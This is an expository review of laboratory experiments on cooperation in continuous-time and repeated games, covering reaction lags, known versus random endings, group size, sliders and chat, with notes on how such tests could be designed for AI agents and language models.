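Calford and Oprea attribute the gradual change to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players know the rules and payoffs but not what their partner plans to do. Suppose a player expects her partner either to enter now or to wait until t = 0.4, and whoever waits replies to an entry as fast as possible. With a half-second lag, the payoff formula gives her the following points.

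| Moment | Her choice | Partner enters now | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a 60-second match | Enter | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| | Wait | 19.8 | 36.0 |
| 12 seconds into a 60-second match | Enter | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| | Wait | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| Start of a 10-second match | Enter | 20.0 | 43.5 |
| | Wait | 18.6 | 36.0 |

At the start of the 60-second match, a player who waits risks 0.2 points for a possible gain of 12, so waiting is worthwhile even if she thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that her partner will wait too. By 12 seconds, there is little left to gain, and she needs to be about 53 percent sure that her partner will wait. In the 10-second match, the same half-second is a much larger share of the game, and entering at once earns more whatever her partner does.

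A player who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should therefore enter when the required probability passes 50 percent. In order of decreasing lag, across the three continuous conditions and the one with the freeze, this happens at 0, 0.198, 0.308 and 0.4 of the match. The observed median entry times were 0.022, 0.188, 0.325 and 0.392.

To allow for more than two possible plans, Calford and Oprea also tried three simple decision rules. The most accurate was minimax regret, under which a player chooses the plan whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what she earns and what she could have earned if she had known her partner's plan. In the 60-second match, a player who enters at 12 seconds could have earned 3.7 points more if her partner would have waited until 24. If her partner instead enters just before her, she also misses about 3.7 points. Entering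 earlier would increase the first regret and entering later would increase the second, so entering at 12 seconds keeps the worst regret smallest.

They applied these rules after seeing the data, and minimax regret fit best of the three, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Stronger evidence comes from two further conditions, in which they cut the payoff for leading by lowering one parameter from 4 to 1.4. In the stepped matches, subgame perfection still predicts immediate entry, but minimax regret predicts entry at 0.2, and the median rose from 0 to about 0.2. With the freeze, neither theory predicts a change, and the median stayed at about 0.4. These conditions weren't designed to test minimax regret, but they show that people don't enter immediately just because a match runs in steps.

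The rule also fits Friedman and Oprea's prisoner's dilemma, where it implies that nobody should defect first until xτ/(10 − y) before the end, the break-even point between defecting too early and waiting too long. For the continuous matches, Calford and Oprea calculate that cooperation should last until at least 58.9, 58.5, 56.5 and 55.5 seconds for the four payoff sets, from Easy to Hard. The median pair last cooperated at 59.6, 58.4, 58.4 and 57.6 seconds. This test is fairly easy to pass because any later time is also consistent with the rule, but exact backward induction fails it badly because it predicts no cooperation.

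Even after dozens of matches, players didn't move towards the equilibrium prediction. Calford and Oprea attribute this to players seeing little evidence that would change their minds. A player who always enters at 12 seconds learns how often partners enter earlier, but not how long the others would have waited. A learning agent could get stuck in the same way if its training partners' plans stay hidden once it has acted.

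### Removing the lag in a simulator

Many tests of AI agents pause while a model produces its answer, but the pause alone doesn't remove the reaction lag. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has 60 steps, and in each step an agent earns x = 18 for defecting alone and y = 4 if both defect. One agent defects in step 30. If the simulator waits for the other agent's reply but applies it from step 31, the defector earns 18 for the whole of step 30. The lag is 1/60 of the match whether the model took a second or an hour to answer. To remove the lag, the simulator has to show the defection to the partner, accept a reply and apply both choices before it adds any payoffs for step 30. If the partner retaliates, both agents earn 4 for that step.

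Calford and Oprea's game needed only one reply, because nobody could leave the market after entering. In a prisoner's dilemma, the first agent may switch back to cooperation after its partner retaliates, and the partner may then respond to that switch. In Rosu's theoretical trading game, several stages can happen at the same instant, and the clock restarts only when nobody makes a further trade. A simulator could do the same by asking for replies until neither agent switches. But two agents might keep replying to each other forever, so the tester needs to limit the number of switches at one instant, similar to the cap in Simon and Stinchcombe's theory. The agents should know this limit, because otherwise the one with the last switch can exploit a partner that is no longer allowed to reply.

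Including a zero lag can distinguish agents that would look identical in an ordinary test. At a lag of 5 percent of the match, an agent that follows exact backward induction and one that weighs its uncertainty as people seem to would both enter Calford and Oprea's market immediately. The first would do the same at every positive lag, but with zero lag it might wait until 40 percent of the match had passed. The second would wait longer as the lag fell. A tester therefore needs zero and several positive lags, including some well below 1 percent of the match, where the human results differ most from the theory.

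The stepped game with the smaller payoff for leading provides another check, since people waited about 12 seconds in it, while an exact backward inducer would still enter immediately. Simulated time also lets testers change the lag without changing how long an agent has to think, which Calford and Oprea couldn't do when they sped up the clock for people.

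## Known and random endings

Friedman and Oprea's students knew when each match would end, and most pairs stopped cooperating just before then. A random ending removes that knowledge. In games played in rounds, people cooperate more when the ending is random. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) found that in continuous time, people cooperated more in short matches when the ending was known, and that it made no difference in long ones.

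### Games played in rounds

In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a series of prisoner's dilemmas with a new partner in every match. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the match continued with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives an average length of 1, 2 or 4 rounds. In the other sessions, matches lasted exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds, and everybody knew it. Because the average lengths were the same, Dal Bó could separate the effect of an uncertain future from the effect of playing longer.

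How a match would end affected cooperation from the first round. Once players had some practice, 46 percent cooperated in the first round of matches that ended at random after an average of four rounds, compared with 35 percent in matches of exactly four. By the fourth round, 35 percent cooperated in the matches with random endings, while 11 percent did in the fixed-length matches, about the same as in games played only once.

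People also cooperated more when defecting would lose them more in future rounds than it gained at once. With a continuation probability δ, players can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds after the current one, which is one round when δ is 1/2. In Dal Bó's first payoff set (T = 100, R = 65, P = 35), a player who defects against grim trigger gains 35 points at once and loses 30 in each later round, so with one more round expected, the gain exceeds the loss. In his second set, R is 75 and P is 45. Defecting then gains 25 points and loses an expected 30, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second.

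Players in the fixed matches learned to defect. Between the first match and the tenth, cooperation fell from 20 to 7 percent in two-round matches and from 32 to 21 percent in four-round ones. In the longer random matches, it rose slightly, from 40 to 46 percent. But a random ending alone isn't enough to sustain cooperation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), each person played between 23 and 77 random matches, and cooperation fell to low levels wherever the payoffs and continuation probability couldn't support it in equilibrium.

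Results from other experiments seemed to conflict on whether experience makes people defect earlier in matches of fixed length. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed data from five of these experiments and ran a new one, in which people played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds. They found two kinds of learning that move the averages in opposite directions.

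Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on cutoff strategies, which raises early cooperation and can make the average first defection come later, even if no one intends to cooperate more. Meanwhile, experienced players gradually move their cutoffs earlier to defect before their partners do. Once most players used cutoff strategies, the first defection moved earlier in all the data sets.

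The process was slow. In the new eight-round matches, cooperation lasted about six rounds in early matches and only four or five in later ones. Meanwhile, with the milder of the two payoff sets, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent and still wasn't falling in the thirtieth match.

Embrey and colleagues also tested the common idea that longer games produce more cooperation because people can't reason backwards through so many rounds. They compared eight-round matches in which the payoffs made it strongly tempting to defect with four-round matches in which the temptation was milder. In both, cooperating conditionally was worthwhile only if a player was at least about 40 percent confident that the partner would do the same. First-round cooperation was similar, mostly between 40 and 60 percent, although the longer game needed twice as many steps of backward induction. So if an AI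 agent cooperates more in longer games, a tester can't conclude that it reasons poorly about the end.

### Continuous matches of 20 and 60 seconds

Bigoni and colleagues ran Dal Bó's comparison in continuous time. At the University of Bologna, 240 people, 48 in each of five conditions, played 23 matches each and never met the same partner twice. The software advanced in ticks of 0.16 seconds, so players could switch between cooperating and defecting six or seven times a second by touching the screen. Two cooperators earned 1 point per second each, and two defectors earned nothing. A lone defector earned 2 points per second while the partner lost 2.

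In the fixed conditions, matches lasted 20 or 60 seconds and a graph showed the time remaining. In the random conditions, matches averaged the same lengths but could end after any tick. Bigoni and colleagues, who reprint the instructions in their supplement, asked players to imagine a ball being drawn after every tick from a box of black and white balls. A white ball ended the match. For the long matches, 27 of 10,000 balls were white.

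| Match | Mean time a player cooperated | Median | Mean mutual cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, fixed | 65.5% | 84.0% | 61.3% |
| 60 seconds on average, random | 66.9% | 84.8% | 60.8% |
| 20 seconds, fixed | 63.3% | 79.2% | 55.7% |
| 20 seconds on average, random | 52.3% | 47.0% | 44.7% |

The figures cover all 23 matches, including those when people were still learning. In the fixed 60-second matches, the median from the thirteenth match on was 91 percent, in line with Friedman and Oprea's results.

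A known ending did little harm to cooperation because players could react quickly. A player gained about 1 point by defecting just before their partner did, while cooperating for a whole short match earned 20 points. In Dal Bó's four-round matches, by contrast, the last round was a quarter of the game.

Cooperation also collapsed later in the match as players gained experience. In the fixed 60-second matches, pairs gave up mutual cooperation for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in their first six matches, and 7.1 seconds before it in their last five. In the 20-second matches, the average fell from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. The change remained after Bigoni and colleagues accounted for players' faster reactions.

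This is the reverse of what happens in games played in rounds, though the contrast may be weaker than it looks. The average includes pairs whose cooperation collapsed permanently mid-match, so part of the change could come from fewer of these collapses. Unravelling also took many matches to appear in Embrey and colleagues' eight-round games, so 23 matches may be too few to show it here. Bigoni and colleagues leave open whether their players were heading towards full cooperation or some other equilibrium.

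Players also had more chances to respond in the 20-second matches. They took about a second to answer a defection, which left time for about 20 responses, while Dal Bó's fixed matches had at most four rounds. Bigoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Normann and Wallace in which the ending rule took effect only after 22 rounds and made no significant difference. The pattern in continuous time may therefore be partly due to the length of the interaction as well as its speed.

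### Why short random matches slowed learning

None of the equilibrium theories Bigoni and colleagues considered predicts more cooperation with a fixed ending than with a random one, so they looked for the cause of the difference in what players learned from one match to the next.

Suppose one player always defects and the other cooperates until she notices, taking κ seconds to respond. The defector earns 2 points per second until she responds and nothing afterwards. In a match of L seconds, he averages 2κ/L points per second, or 2 if the match ends before she responds. For matches with a random ending, Bigoni and colleagues averaged this rate over all possible lengths, using the values of κ they had observed.

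| Match | κ (seconds) | Defector's average return per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, fixed | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 20 seconds, fixed | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| 60 seconds on average, random | 1.51 | 0.21 |
| 20 seconds on average, random | 1.61 | 0.48 |

Mutual cooperation earns 1 point per second in every condition. In a random match with κ = 1.61, defecting earns more than that if the match ends within 3.2 seconds. About 15 percent of random matches with an average length of 20 seconds end that early, but a fixed 20-second match never does.

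The same figures show how many conditional cooperators a population needs for cooperating to earn more than defecting. Let p be the share of players who cooperate conditionally, and v the defector's return from the table. A conditional cooperator earns 1 with probability p and loses v otherwise, an average of p − (1 − p)v. A defector earns an average of pv. The cooperator earns more when p is greater than v. In the short random matches, cooperating is the better choice only if more than 48 percent of the others cooperate conditionally, compared with 6, 14 and 21 percent in the other three conditions.

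In the first six matches, between 25 and 41 percent of players used strategies that led to permanent defection when paired with each other. By the last five, that share had fallen to between 1 and 7 percent in three of the conditions, but only to 15 percent in the short random matches. Bigoni and colleagues then fitted a simple learning model, in which people become more likely to repeat whatever earned them more in the past. Once the model included each player's past earnings from cooperating and defecting, adding the ending rule explained little more. They hadn't designed the experiment to compare learning theories, so other models might fit as well.

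The figure of 0.48 assumes that a two-second match counts as much as a two-minute one. If players looked at total points instead, defecting against a cooperator would earn about 3.1 points in an average short random match, while mutual cooperation would earn 20. The ratio would then be 0.15, close to the 0.14 in fixed matches. The account therefore works best if people judge each match by how fast they earn points, or if varying lengths make it hard for them to tell which choice earns more.

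To find out whether cooperation suffered because match lengths varied or because players didn't know them, Bigoni and colleagues ran a fifth condition. Its matches had the same lengths as those in the short random condition, but the software announced each length at the start. Players began by cooperating in 77.9 percent of these matches, compared with 65.9 percent when the lengths were unknown, and mean cooperation was 57.1 percent, compared with 52.3 percent. Players were more likely to begin by cooperating when the announced length was longer.

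Bigoni and colleagues conclude that unpredictability reduced cooperation more than variation in match length did. The evidence is clearest for players' opening choices. For mean cooperation, announcing the lengths closed less than half of the 11-point gap between short random and short fixed matches, but 7.0 of 11.6 points after adjusting for differences between participants. Variation in length probably accounted for a good part of the gap, even when players knew the lengths in advance.

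### Episode lengths in training

A reinforcement-learning agent also learns from the matches it plays, so the distribution of episode lengths in training is itself an experimental condition. Two groups of agents could train on episodes averaging 125 ticks, one with a fixed length and the other with random lengths, and gain different experience of defection. Readers could not see this difference in training from a report that gave only the average length.

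How the trainer scores an episode could matter just as much. If the reward is the total number of points, very short episodes contribute little and the advantage of cooperation stays large. If the reward is the total divided by the episode's length, those short episodes make defection look far better, as in the calculation that gave 0.48. How much the agent discounts later rewards also matters, but that is a question about how time passes in training.

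Bigoni and colleagues' announced lengths suggest a control. A tester can train one group of agents with random, unannounced endings, a second on the same sequence of lengths with each one announced at the start, and a third at a fixed length. All three should then play the same test matches. Any difference between the first two groups comes from knowing the length, and any difference between the second and third comes from the variation in length.

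The tester should also record cooperation throughout training. In people, the short random condition mostly slowed the move towards cooperation, so a tester who measures only once could mistake slow learning for a lasting preference for defecting. It is still unknown whether trained agents would show the same delay, and this may depend on the learning algorithm.

### What language models do with a known last round

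Several studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the information language models receive about the ending. None cleanly separates the effect of the ending from the effect of the words describing it.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) comes closest to Dal Bó's design. It tested six models, which newer ones have since replaced, using his first payoff set and the same six ending rules. The prompt stated either the exact number of rounds or the probability of continuing. The human figures below combine both of Dal Bó's payoff sets.

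| Ending | Average rounds | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Fixed | 2 | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| Fixed | 4 | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Random | 1 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Random | 2 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Random | 4 | 37.6% | 37.8% |

A match with a continuation probability of zero is the same game as a match of exactly one round. People treated the two alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a probability. Only the wording or chance can explain this difference of 17 percentage points, which is larger than the 14-point difference between the four-round conditions. Compared with the one-round results, the models' cooperation rose less in longer random matches than in longer fixed ones.

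The average also combines very different results from individual models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 99 to 100 percent of rounds under all three random rules and in 25 to 38 percent under the fixed ones. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated under either kind of rule. In the four-round conditions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less with a random ending, so the overall increase came from the two Claude models.

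Raising the continuation probability from 1/2 to 3/4 did not change the models' average cooperation, although with these payoffs cooperation is an equilibrium only at the higher probability. In Dal Bó's sessions with the same payoffs, cooperation roughly doubled, from about 17 to 36 percent. Tewolde and colleagues also found that cooperation in their repeated games hardly changed as the continuation probability varied between 0.7 and 0.9. Their result is less informative, because with their prisoner's dilemma payoffs grim trigger supports cooperation at any probability above 1/2. A better test would include probabilities both below and above 1/2.

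*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a ten-round public-goods game with groups of four. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. The models were versions of Qwen 2.5, an older family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest instruction-tuned version contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a continuation probability than when it gave a known ending. Smaller versions contributed the same under both prompts.

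Even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. Teo concludes that the model associates an open-ended game with cooperation and doesn't reason backwards from the end. The models' contributions also mostly stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, while the human comparison group's fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

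Other models do react to a last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation*, recorded 7,668 ten-round sequences from 25 models that knew the length. Some models kept cooperating most of the time even in round 10, and others defected throughout. A third group cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. People typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round, so this group took the first step of backward induction more reliably than people do, but it did not extend it to earlier rounds.

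A model can react to the last round only if it knows which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every match had 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent to the end. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction for a known ending. The revised version withdrew the comparison because the models were not told the length. Testers should therefore keep the exact prompt with the results.

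Even a model that mentions the ending may not act on it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), matches stopped after each round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 percent. In one explanation, an OpenAI model noted the 75 percent chance of stopping and then chose cooperation to build trust, although on average only a third of a round would follow.

The comparison would be cleaner if the prompts differed only in the ending rule and the matches had the same expected length. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proposes fixed-length controls of this kind, following Dal Bó. Adding a one-round match with each wording would measure the wording's effect directly, as Zheng and colleagues' results happen to do. The tester could also ask each agent to predict its partner's next choice. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*,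 Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found that people's predictions were generally accurate and that they expected behaviour to develop differently in fixed and random matches.

Learning across matches needs a separate test, because a language model usually starts each match without any memory of the last. *SODE* (2026) tests this with five agents who see the history of the current match and anonymous totals of past choices, and tracks whether the first defection moves to earlier rounds. Embrey and colleagues' results suggest recording the last round of cooperation too, because the first defection can move later while players are still learning to use a cutoff. All the language-model studies described here used rounds. Because people respond so differently to endings in fast play, a tester would have to repeat the comparison with short ticks before applying these studies' results to agents that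 act continuously.

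## Larger groups, graded choices and communication

All the continuous-time experiments described so far had two players with two choices each. Fast reactions support cooperation in that setting because a player who sees a defection knows who defected and can respond alone. When experimenters add players or replace the two choices with a range, people react just as fast but cooperate much less.

### Groups of two to nine players

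In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had 142 people at the University of Düsseldorf play continuous-time dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. A session normally had 24 participants, exactly enough for one group of each size, and the software reshuffled them before each of 21 matches. Each match ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Players had two buttons in half of the sessions and a slider in the other half.

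In most group games, an extra player also changes how much a defector gains, so a fall in cooperation could come from the payoffs or from the number of people. Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept the main payoffs constant. If a fraction c of the other members cooperates, a cooperator earns

cR + (1 − c)S,

and a defector earns

cT + (1 − c)P.

In a group of any size, everyone earns R if all cooperate and P if nobody does, a lone defector earns T, and a lone cooperator earns S. The three payoff sets were as follows, with x and y on Friedman and Oprea's scale.

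| Payoff set | R | P | T | S | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 14 | 10 | 18 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Defensive | 14 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Offensive | 14 | 10 | 22 | 6 | 20 | 5 |

The Offensive set is a borderline case, because at x = 20 taking turns pays as much as steady cooperation.

With two buttons, players cooperated on average 57.2 percent of the time in pairs, and this share fell steadily with group size to 13.2 percent in groups of nine. Practice raised cooperation only in pairs and groups of three, by 29 and 45 percentage points respectively between the first seven matches and the last seven. Groups of four or more lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute of a match. Cooperation in groups of three also declined at first but then recovered to the level of pairs, though only a minority of matches lasted long enough to show this recovery.

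These averages count each player separately, which makes the larger groups look more cooperative than they were. A group of nine with one player who always cooperates scores 11 percent on this measure, but its mutual cooperation rate is zero. In groups of four or more, the members hardly ever all cooperated at once, and everybody was defecting for roughly 40 percent of the first 30 seconds. A test of AI groups should report both the average and the mutual cooperation rate.

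At every group size, people cooperated most under the Neutral payoffs and least under the Offensive ones. Adding players significantly reduced cooperation under the Neutral and Defensive payoffs but not under the Offensive ones, probably because pairs already cooperated little under those.

### Comparing the pairs with earlier pairs

The average of 57 percent is closer to Friedman and Oprea's average of about 71 percent than to their median of about 90. The Defensive payoffs are the same ones Bigoni and colleagues used, and pairs behaved similarly in the two experiments when matches ended at random after an average of 60 seconds. The averages were 65.5 percent in Düsseldorf and 66.9 percent in Bologna, and the medians were 93.3 and 84.8 percent, respectively.

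Pairs cooperated more with the Neutral payoffs than with the Defensive ones, and cooperation across the three payoff sets averaged 57.2 percent, so pairs with the Offensive payoffs must have cooperated less than 41 percent of the time.

The median for the Neutral pairs, 78.4 percent, is still lower than the 93.1 percent for Friedman and Oprea's Easy pairs. The Easy payoffs are slightly milder, at x = 14 and y = 4, but practice probably matters more. Friedman and Oprea's figures come from people who had already played about 12 matches in pairs, while the typical person in Düsseldorf played in a pair only twice all session. The sample is also small, with 21 pair matches for each payoff set.

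Bad experiences in large groups could also have made people less willing to cooperate in pairs. Martínez-Martínez and Normann found little sign of this, since having come from a smaller group made no significant difference. But their test covers only the previous match, and everybody spent most of the session in groups of four or more.

### How much confidence cooperation requires

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the effect of group size with constant payoffs to strategic uncertainty. They extend a calculation that economists had used for two players.

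With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0, a lone defector earns 1 + g and a lone cooperator loses l. Suppose that each of the other N − 1 players independently uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If the game continues with probability δ after each tick, it lasts δ/(1 − δ) further ticks on average.

A player who always defects earns p(1 + g) on average in the first tick and nothing afterwards, because her defection sets off everybody else's. A player who uses grim trigger earns p − (1 − p)l in the first tick. After that she earns 1 per tick, but only if all the others also began by cooperating, which happens with probability p^(N − 1). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

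p^(N − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ pg + (1 − p)l.

The right-hand side is what she gives up in the first tick, and the left-hand side is what she can expect to gain later. Group size appears only in the exponent.

With the Neutral payoffs, g and l are both 1, so the right-hand side is 1 for any p. The software advanced in ticks of a tenth of a second, which makes δ 599/600 and the expected number of further ticks 599. For N = 2, the condition is p ≥ 1/599, so a player should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 0.17 percent chance that her partner will. For N = 9, it is p⁸ ≥ 1/599, or p ≥ 0.45. The required chance that everyone else cooperates is still 0.17 percent, but that now depends on eight people, so she needs far more confidence in each of them.

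This calculation assumes that players respond within a tenth of a second, but people are slower. The table also gives results for response times of one second and 7.5 seconds. The longer one would divide an average match into eight rounds.

| Players | Confidence needed in each other player, 0.1 s | 1 s | 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 14% |
| 3 | 4% | 13% | 38% |
| 4 | 12% | 26% | 52% |
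| 6 | 28% | 44% | 68% |
| 9 | 45% | 60% | 78% |

Faster responses help groups of every size, but larger groups much less. In a pair, responding twice as fast roughly halves the confidence a player needs. In a group of nine, responses must be about 256 times as fast to halve it, because that confidence, as a probability, is raised to the eighth power in the condition.

The condition shows when cooperating is worthwhile but doesn't predict how many people will cooperate, and it covers only two strategies. Under grim trigger, a single defector ends cooperation for everybody, but real groups can be more tolerant. With the Neutral payoffs, if one member of a group of nine defects and the others keep cooperating, each cooperator still earns 13 points, more than the 10 they would earn if everyone defected. But the defector earns 18, and the others can see that defecting earns more.

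For AI agents, the weakest assumption may be that players decide independently. Martínez-Martínez and Normann discuss experiments with two, four and ten players by Boczoń and colleagues, who analyse both independent and perfectly correlated choices. Nine copies of one model with the same instructions might all make the same choice. If they always did, a tenth player would face either nine cooperators or none, and would need only as much confidence to cooperate as in a two-player game. The same would hold for any group size. A group of identical agents could therefore cooperate where a group of different models would not, so a tester should try both and report which kind of group produced each result.

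### A slider instead of two buttons

In the slider sessions, players could choose any level of cooperation from none to full. With the Neutral payoffs, two players who both set their sliders halfway earn 12 points, midway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

Players given a slider in Düsseldorf didn't build up cooperation gradually. They cooperated far less than with two buttons, and only a few pairs reached full mutual cooperation. Several theoretical models predict what economists call gradualism, in which a player risks a little, waits for the others to match it, and then goes further. A slider allows this, which seems to make cooperation safer to start.

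The slider's estimated effect is −0.289, a drop of 29 percentage points in cooperation, but that figure is for a hypothetical group of size zero at the very start of a session. With the other fitted terms included, the slider lowered cooperation by about 25 points for a pair with the Neutral payoffs in a 60-second match in the middle of the session. It made almost no difference for a group of nine, because groups that large hardly cooperated even without it. Practice did little to raise cooperation, which declined from match to match apart from brief rises in the smallest groups near the end of the session.

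The equilibrium conditions don't explain this failure. Let σ be the level at which everybody sets the slider. Grim trigger can sustain that level if the continuation probability is at least 1/2 with the Neutral payoffs, 1 − σ/2 with the Defensive ones and (1 + σ)/3 with the Offensive ones. Partial cooperation is therefore as easy to sustain as full cooperation with the Neutral payoffs, somewhat harder with the Defensive ones and easier with the Offensive ones. The actual probability was 0.998, far above these thresholds except at the very lowest settings with the Defensive payoffs.

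According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, too few players were willing to make the sacrifice of raising their own level so that others would follow. Ambiguity may have added to the problem. A player who presses "cooperate" makes an offer that her partner can only accept or refuse. If she moves a slider to 0.3 instead, her partner can't tell whether this is a first step or as far as she will go. If he answers with 0.2, she has to decide whether he is cooperating or exploiting her.

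Earlier studies of graded choices found smaller effects. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Gangadharan and Nikiforakis in which groups of four cooperated somewhat less in the early rounds with ten contribution levels than with two, while pairs cooperated equally in both versions. They also cite Kartal and colleagues, who found that some people did build up trust gradually in a game with three levels. The large effect in continuous time comes from three sessions with each version at one laboratory, so its size is uncertain. The effect is still a good reason not to assume that an agent that cooperates when it has two actions will also cooperate when it has twenty.

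### Four players, one pot and ten minutes

In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment* (Oprea, Charness and Friedman, 2014), groups of four students at Santa Cruz used sliders throughout. Each player had 25 tokens. A token she kept earned her 1 point, and a token she contributed earned every member, including her, 0.3 points. If nobody contributed, each player earned 25 points; if everybody contributed everything, each earned 30. A lone free-rider earned 47.5 and left the other three with 22.5 each. A lone contributor earned 7.5.

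Oprea and colleagues chose these payoffs to make cooperation difficult. On the scale used above, g and l are both 3.5. In Friedman and Oprea's Hard game both are 4, which is slightly less favorable to cooperation, yet the median pair there cooperated for 81 percent of the match. If groups of four fail to cooperate in Oprea and colleagues' game, the payoffs alone can't be the reason.

Each group played a single ten-minute match, either in continuous time or in ten one-minute rounds. Both formats worked as in Friedman and Oprea's experiment.

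Some groups couldn't communicate. Others had a chat window where they could type anything except their identity or plans for after the session. A third set could only use buttons to name another player's colour and send "go left", "go right", "stay still" or "ok". The table shows contributions out of 25 tokens. The averages come from a draft that Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2012) circulated under the same title.

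| Communication | Format | Groups | Median | Mean | Share of choices at the full 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ten rounds | 5 | 0.71 | 4.21 | 2% |
| None | Continuous | 5 | 3.89 | 7.35 | 10% |
| Preset messages | Ten rounds | 5 | 5.77 | 8.35 | 4% |
| Preset messages | Continuous | 6 | 7.26 | 10.13 | 15% |
| Free chat | Ten rounds | 5 | 10.75 | 11.94 | 24% |
| Free chat | Continuous | 6 | 25.00 | 18.87 | 67% |

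Without communication, the median contribution in continuous time was only 16 percent of the optimum. It was higher than in rounds, but with five groups in each condition, the difference in average contributions wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). Contributions declined over the match in both formats.

With free chat, the median contribution in continuous time rose almost immediately to 100 percent and stayed there to the end. In rounds it was 43 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.03), although groups varied a lot. In continuous time, four of the six chatting groups contributed between 80 and 97 percent on average, and the other two contributed 42 and 48 percent. In rounds, one group reached 70 percent and the other four were between 40 and 47 percent.

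Preset messages had no significant effect in either format. But with five or six groups per condition, Oprea and colleagues could reliably detect only large effects, so a smaller one can't be ruled out. Average contributions in rounds were about twice as high with preset messages as without any, and one of the six continuous groups with preset messages had a median contribution of nearly 25. The evidence that free chat works better than preset messages in continuous time is only suggestive (p = 0.065).

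### Signals and punishment in a group

Players in pairs can start cooperation and threaten to end it by switching briefly, and they lose little by doing so. In Oprea and colleagues' game, a player loses more by switching briefly, and the others learn less from it.

Contributing is worthwhile only if all four players do it. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three earn 22.5 points each, less than the 25 they would get if nobody contributed. A player who starts contributing alone earns 17.5 points less than if she kept her tokens. Full cooperation later earns her only 5 points more than keeping them, so she needs three and a half seconds of it to make up for each second alone.

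The others may also misread her. If she moves her slider to 25 for a few seconds and then back, they might take it as a request to contribute, or think it is now somebody else's turn. Or they might wait to see whether anyone responds.

Punishment can also be misread. When a player cuts her contribution to punish a free-rider, the other contributors lose too, and they may take the cut for another defection. To deter free-riding, the contributors would have to agree on when to cut their contributions and by how much, which they can't easily do by moving sliders.

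Players' movements fit this account. Oprea and colleagues added up how far each person moved the slider over the ten minutes. In continuous time without communication, the average was 796 tokens, equivalent to crossing the range 32 times. With free chat it fell to 207. People who couldn't talk evidently kept adjusting their contributions without settling. When the game was played in rounds, chat instead raised the average from 31 to 70 tokens, because groups without it had mostly drifted towards zero and stayed there.

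The chat logs show that, in continuous time, three of the six groups reached an agreement among all four members and kept it, apart from short lapses. A fourth group contributed almost everything from the start without any explicit agreement, and its members congratulated one another on being a good team. The two weakest groups never reached a lasting agreement to contribute in full. In one, members took turns free-riding, which worked until somebody proposed that everyone contribute half, and then cooperation broke down. In the other, only three players agreed, and their deal soon collapsed. Two of them later contributed everything for about five minutes, apparently not minding that the other two members of the group gave nothing.

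Chat also gave people a way to punish a free-rider without hurting anyone else. In one group, two players briefly cut their contributions near the end of the match. The other two scolded them, and they restored their contributions within seconds.

When the match was divided into one-minute rounds, groups agreed less often and broke more of their agreements. Only three groups reached a four-person agreement before the last few minutes, and two of those agreements failed. Someone who broke an agreement collected the free-rider's payoff for a full minute, a tenth of the match, and the others then had to wait another minute to see whether their complaints had worked. Two groups reached a late agreement and contributed everything in the final round, although cooperation usually collapses at the end when players know when the game will finish.

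Players couldn't do most of this with preset messages. A player could tell Green to move right, but she couldn't promise to follow, make her own contribution conditional on his, or object when he went back on a deal. Oprea and colleagues think preset messages achieved so little because players couldn't use them to make clear agreements. They had too few groups to prove this, but the contents of the chats support their explanation.

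More rounds probably wouldn't have replaced chat either. Oprea and colleagues cite an experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton in which groups contributed about as much over 50 rounds as over 10 when members had no separate way to punish one another.

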